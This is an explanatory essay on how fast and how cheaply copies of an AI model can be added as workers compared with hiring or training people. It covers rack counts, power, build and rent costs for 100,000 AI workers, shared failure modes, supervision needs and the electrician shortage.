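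Hiring from abroad gives a country workers whom another country has already trained. The economist Dean Baker writes in *Fewer Immigrants Means Fewer Workers, Less Growth* that immigrants accounted for 6.6 million of the 19.2 million jobs that the US economy added between 2014 and 2024. Globally, hiring from abroad only moves workers between countries, and it depends on immigration policy.

Hiring doctors from abroad shortens the wait but doesn't remove it, because a graduate of a foreign medical school generally still needs a US residency, which takes three to nine years. NRMP's *2026 Match by the Number* (2026) shows that 6,733 foreign citizens who had trained abroad got first-year residency posts, 16.4% of the total. Among foreign-born applicants, 54.4% of those who needed a visa got a post, the lowest share in five years, compared with 67.9% of those who already had permanent residence.

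### Three speeds of adding copies

The quickest way to add copies is to use racks that already run the model but have room for more users. Each new copy joins the existing batch, so it can start within seconds. In the idealised Kimi K2.6 example, going from 400 to 869 users raises a rack's total output by 78%.

An idle rack has to load the model before it can run copies. K2.6's weights take up 500 gigabytes, so loading them from storage at an illustrative 5 gigabytes a second would take 100 seconds. The supplier also has to start and check the software, so the whole process might take several minutes.

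Moving chips from other work usually takes days to weeks. An AI developer can take them from its own research, or a customer can rent chips that someone else has given up. Anthropic expected to have the chips it leased from SpaceX within the month. Moving chips doesn't increase the number of copies the world can run, just as hiring a software developer from a rival doesn't increase the number of software developers.

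Building new data center capacity takes months to years. The first Colossus data center took about four months and the first Abilene building about 16 months, and waiting for a grid connection can add several years.

Hiring people is sometimes faster than adding copies. An employer who needs ten developers next month can probably hire them long before a supplier could build a datacenter. In larger numbers, copies can be added faster, because new datacenters expand computing capacity by a much larger percentage than training expands the workforce. At Epoch AI's growth rate of 3.4-fold a year, the number of copies would multiply by about 450 in five years, while the US labour force would grow by 1.6%. Growth in chip supply may well slow before then, but it could slow a great deal and still be much faster than growth in the workforce.

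### Adding 100,000 workers

Suppose an employer wants the work of 100,000 people on tasks that a model like GPT-5 can do. At Epoch AI's estimate of 0.8 million to 8 million tokens per working day, this takes 80 billion to 800 billion tokens a day. With short contexts, a GB200 rack running K2.6 produces about 400,000 tokens a second. The number of racks is:

racks = 100,000 × tokens per working day ÷ (400,000 × 86,400 seconds)

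This comes to between 2.3 and 23 racks. With the longest contexts in Epoch AI's estimates, the same work needs about 40 times as many racks.

Each rack draws roughly 140 kilowatts, based on the Abilene site, where each building has about 103 megawatts of computing equipment and the equivalent of 127,000 H100s. At 2.4 H100 equivalents per chip and 72 chips per rack, a building would hold about 735 racks. At the earlier figure of $44 billion per gigawatt, a rack and its share of the datacenter cost about $6.2 million. The rents in the table use the retail price of $288 an hour for a rack.

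| Context | Tokens per working day | Racks | Power | Cost to build | Build cost per worker | Rent per worker per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.8 million | 2.3 | 0.3 MW | $14 million | $140 | $0.16 |
| Short | 8 million | 23 | 3.2 MW | $140 million | $1,400 | $1.60 |
| Long | 0.8 million | 93 | 13 MW | $570 million | $5,700 | $6.40 |
| Long | 8 million | 930 | 130 MW | $5.7 billion | $57,000 | $64 |

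Cooling and other overheads would increase the power by 20% to 50%. The earlier ratio of 14.6 workers per H100 equivalent gives about 40 racks, 5.5 megawatts and $240 million, which falls between the table's second and third rows.

A large cloud company could probably find three racks almost at once. Even 930 racks would be less than 2% of the GB200 and GB300 racks that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. But they would fill one and a quarter Abilene buildings, so an employer who could not rent them might wait more than a year for them. By comparison, 100,000 people is nearly as many as earned a US computing degree in 2022–23.

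The example assumes that K2.6 needs as many tokens as GPT-5 for the same work, which is plausible but untested. It also assumes that the racks run at full capacity day and night. Fitting all the work into one eight-hour shift would take three times as many racks.

Some of the table's assumptions make copies look too cheap, because they leave out failed attempts, checking and the cost of training the model. The long-context rows probably make copies look too expensive, because they leave out the savings from caching.

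### The cost of adding a worker

Educating a person can cost more than the hardware for an AI worker. A student who could have earned half the US median wage of $50,980 gives up about $102,000 over four years, before paying tuition. Only the last row of the table, at $57,000 per worker, is near that amount.

But hardware wears out or becomes obsolete much sooner than a person retires. If it lasts five years, $57,000 of hardware costs $11,400 per year of work. The student's lost pay, spread over a 40-year career, comes to about $2,500 a year. In the other three rows, the hardware costs $1,140 a year or less.

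Wages matter much more than either of these costs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the median pay of a developer or tester at $64.44 an hour, or about $515 for an eight-hour day. Renting the hardware costs $64 even in the most expensive row. Most of the saving on tasks the model can do therefore comes from lower running costs and only a little from avoiding a person's education.

### Moving workers to other jobs

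A supplier can use the same copy of a model to sort invoices in the morning and test software in the afternoon, or load a different model onto the same servers within minutes. By contrast, an accountant who wants to become a nurse has to earn a new qualification, and a doctor who changes specialty may have to repeat years of residency.

Adding copies helps only with work that a model can do and is legally allowed to do. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that an accountant who files a report with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must be a licensed Certified Public Accountant. An agent might prepare a company's accounts, but the company still needs a licensed person to sign them. Every US state also requires doctors to have a licence.

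People can sometimes move to work that no model can do yet. A developer who loses routine programming tasks to an agent may be able to spend more time finding out what customers need. An idle server rack can't do that work until someone develops a model that can do it well enough.

### Would the copies be as useful as 100,000 people?

Copies of one model tend to fail on the same tasks. On the METR tasks that GPT-5 failed every time, a thousand more copies would have used more tokens without solving them. People differ in training and experience, so one of a thousand extra people might well know the answer.

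Shared weaknesses also make checking less effective. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, an error has a one in 1,000 chance of getting past all three. If they are copies that always miss the same errors, the chance is still one in ten. Using models from different developers should help, but those models may have learned some of the same mistakes from similar data.

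Because copies share the same weights, a developer can correct a fault in all of them with one update. Epoch AI suggests that millions of AI workers could also pool what they learn on the job and acquire missing skills very quickly. The developer would have to collect those lessons and either train on them or store them where other copies can use them. A company may refuse to share what an agent learned from the company's private records.

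New employees and new copies both lack knowledge of the company. An employee learns about its customers and unwritten rules over months and usually remembers them, while a copy needs the relevant information in its context or in records it can search. Writing that information down takes time, but every copy can then use it at once. Long notes also take up context, so work that depends heavily on company knowledge may need closer to 930 racks than three.

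Employers may also need time to reorganise their work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) notes that technology has historically changed occupations gradually, partly because employers and workers have to learn how to use it. This is a reason to expect a delay between adding copies and getting useful work from them. But the bureau also warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than in the past.

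Supervision could limit the number of AI workers more than hardware does. If each hour of AI work takes ten minutes to check, 100,000 AI workers need nearly 17,000 full-time checkers. That is less than 1% of US software developers and testers, so employers could probably find them among existing staff. Ten million AI workers would need about 1.7 million checkers, almost 90% of US developers and testers. Beyond some point, employers would have to automate the checks or train more people before they could use more copies.

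Some jobs are mostly work that a copy on a server cannot do. A nurse, for example, gives medicines, watches patients and often has to lift them. Software could take over some of the record-keeping and help draft care plans, which would give nurses more time with patients. But a hospital that needed another nurse on a night shift could not use extra copies of a language model instead, however many it could run.

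Extra copies could make the most difference in fields with few trained people. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the frontier developers employed roughly 10,000 people, not all of them researchers. On the research tasks that a model can do, 100,000 human-equivalent AI workers would outnumber those employees ten to one, but they would add less than 0.1% to the US labour force.

### Datacenters need electricians

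The supply of new copies depends on trained people. Building datacenters requires electricians, who are already scarce and usually train in apprenticeships that last several years. A developer can hire electricians away from other projects by paying more, but this delays those projects. Datacenters and the power plants that supply them also need staff once they are running. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects an industry group that includes computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting to add 120,400 US jobs by 2035, a rise of 25.1%.

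About 3,000 people are building the Abilene site, which will have room for about 15 million human-equivalent AI workers, or roughly 5,000 per construction worker. A shortage of a few hundred electricians could therefore delay millions of AI workers, but training those electricians would take far less effort than training millions of people to do the work those AI systems would do.
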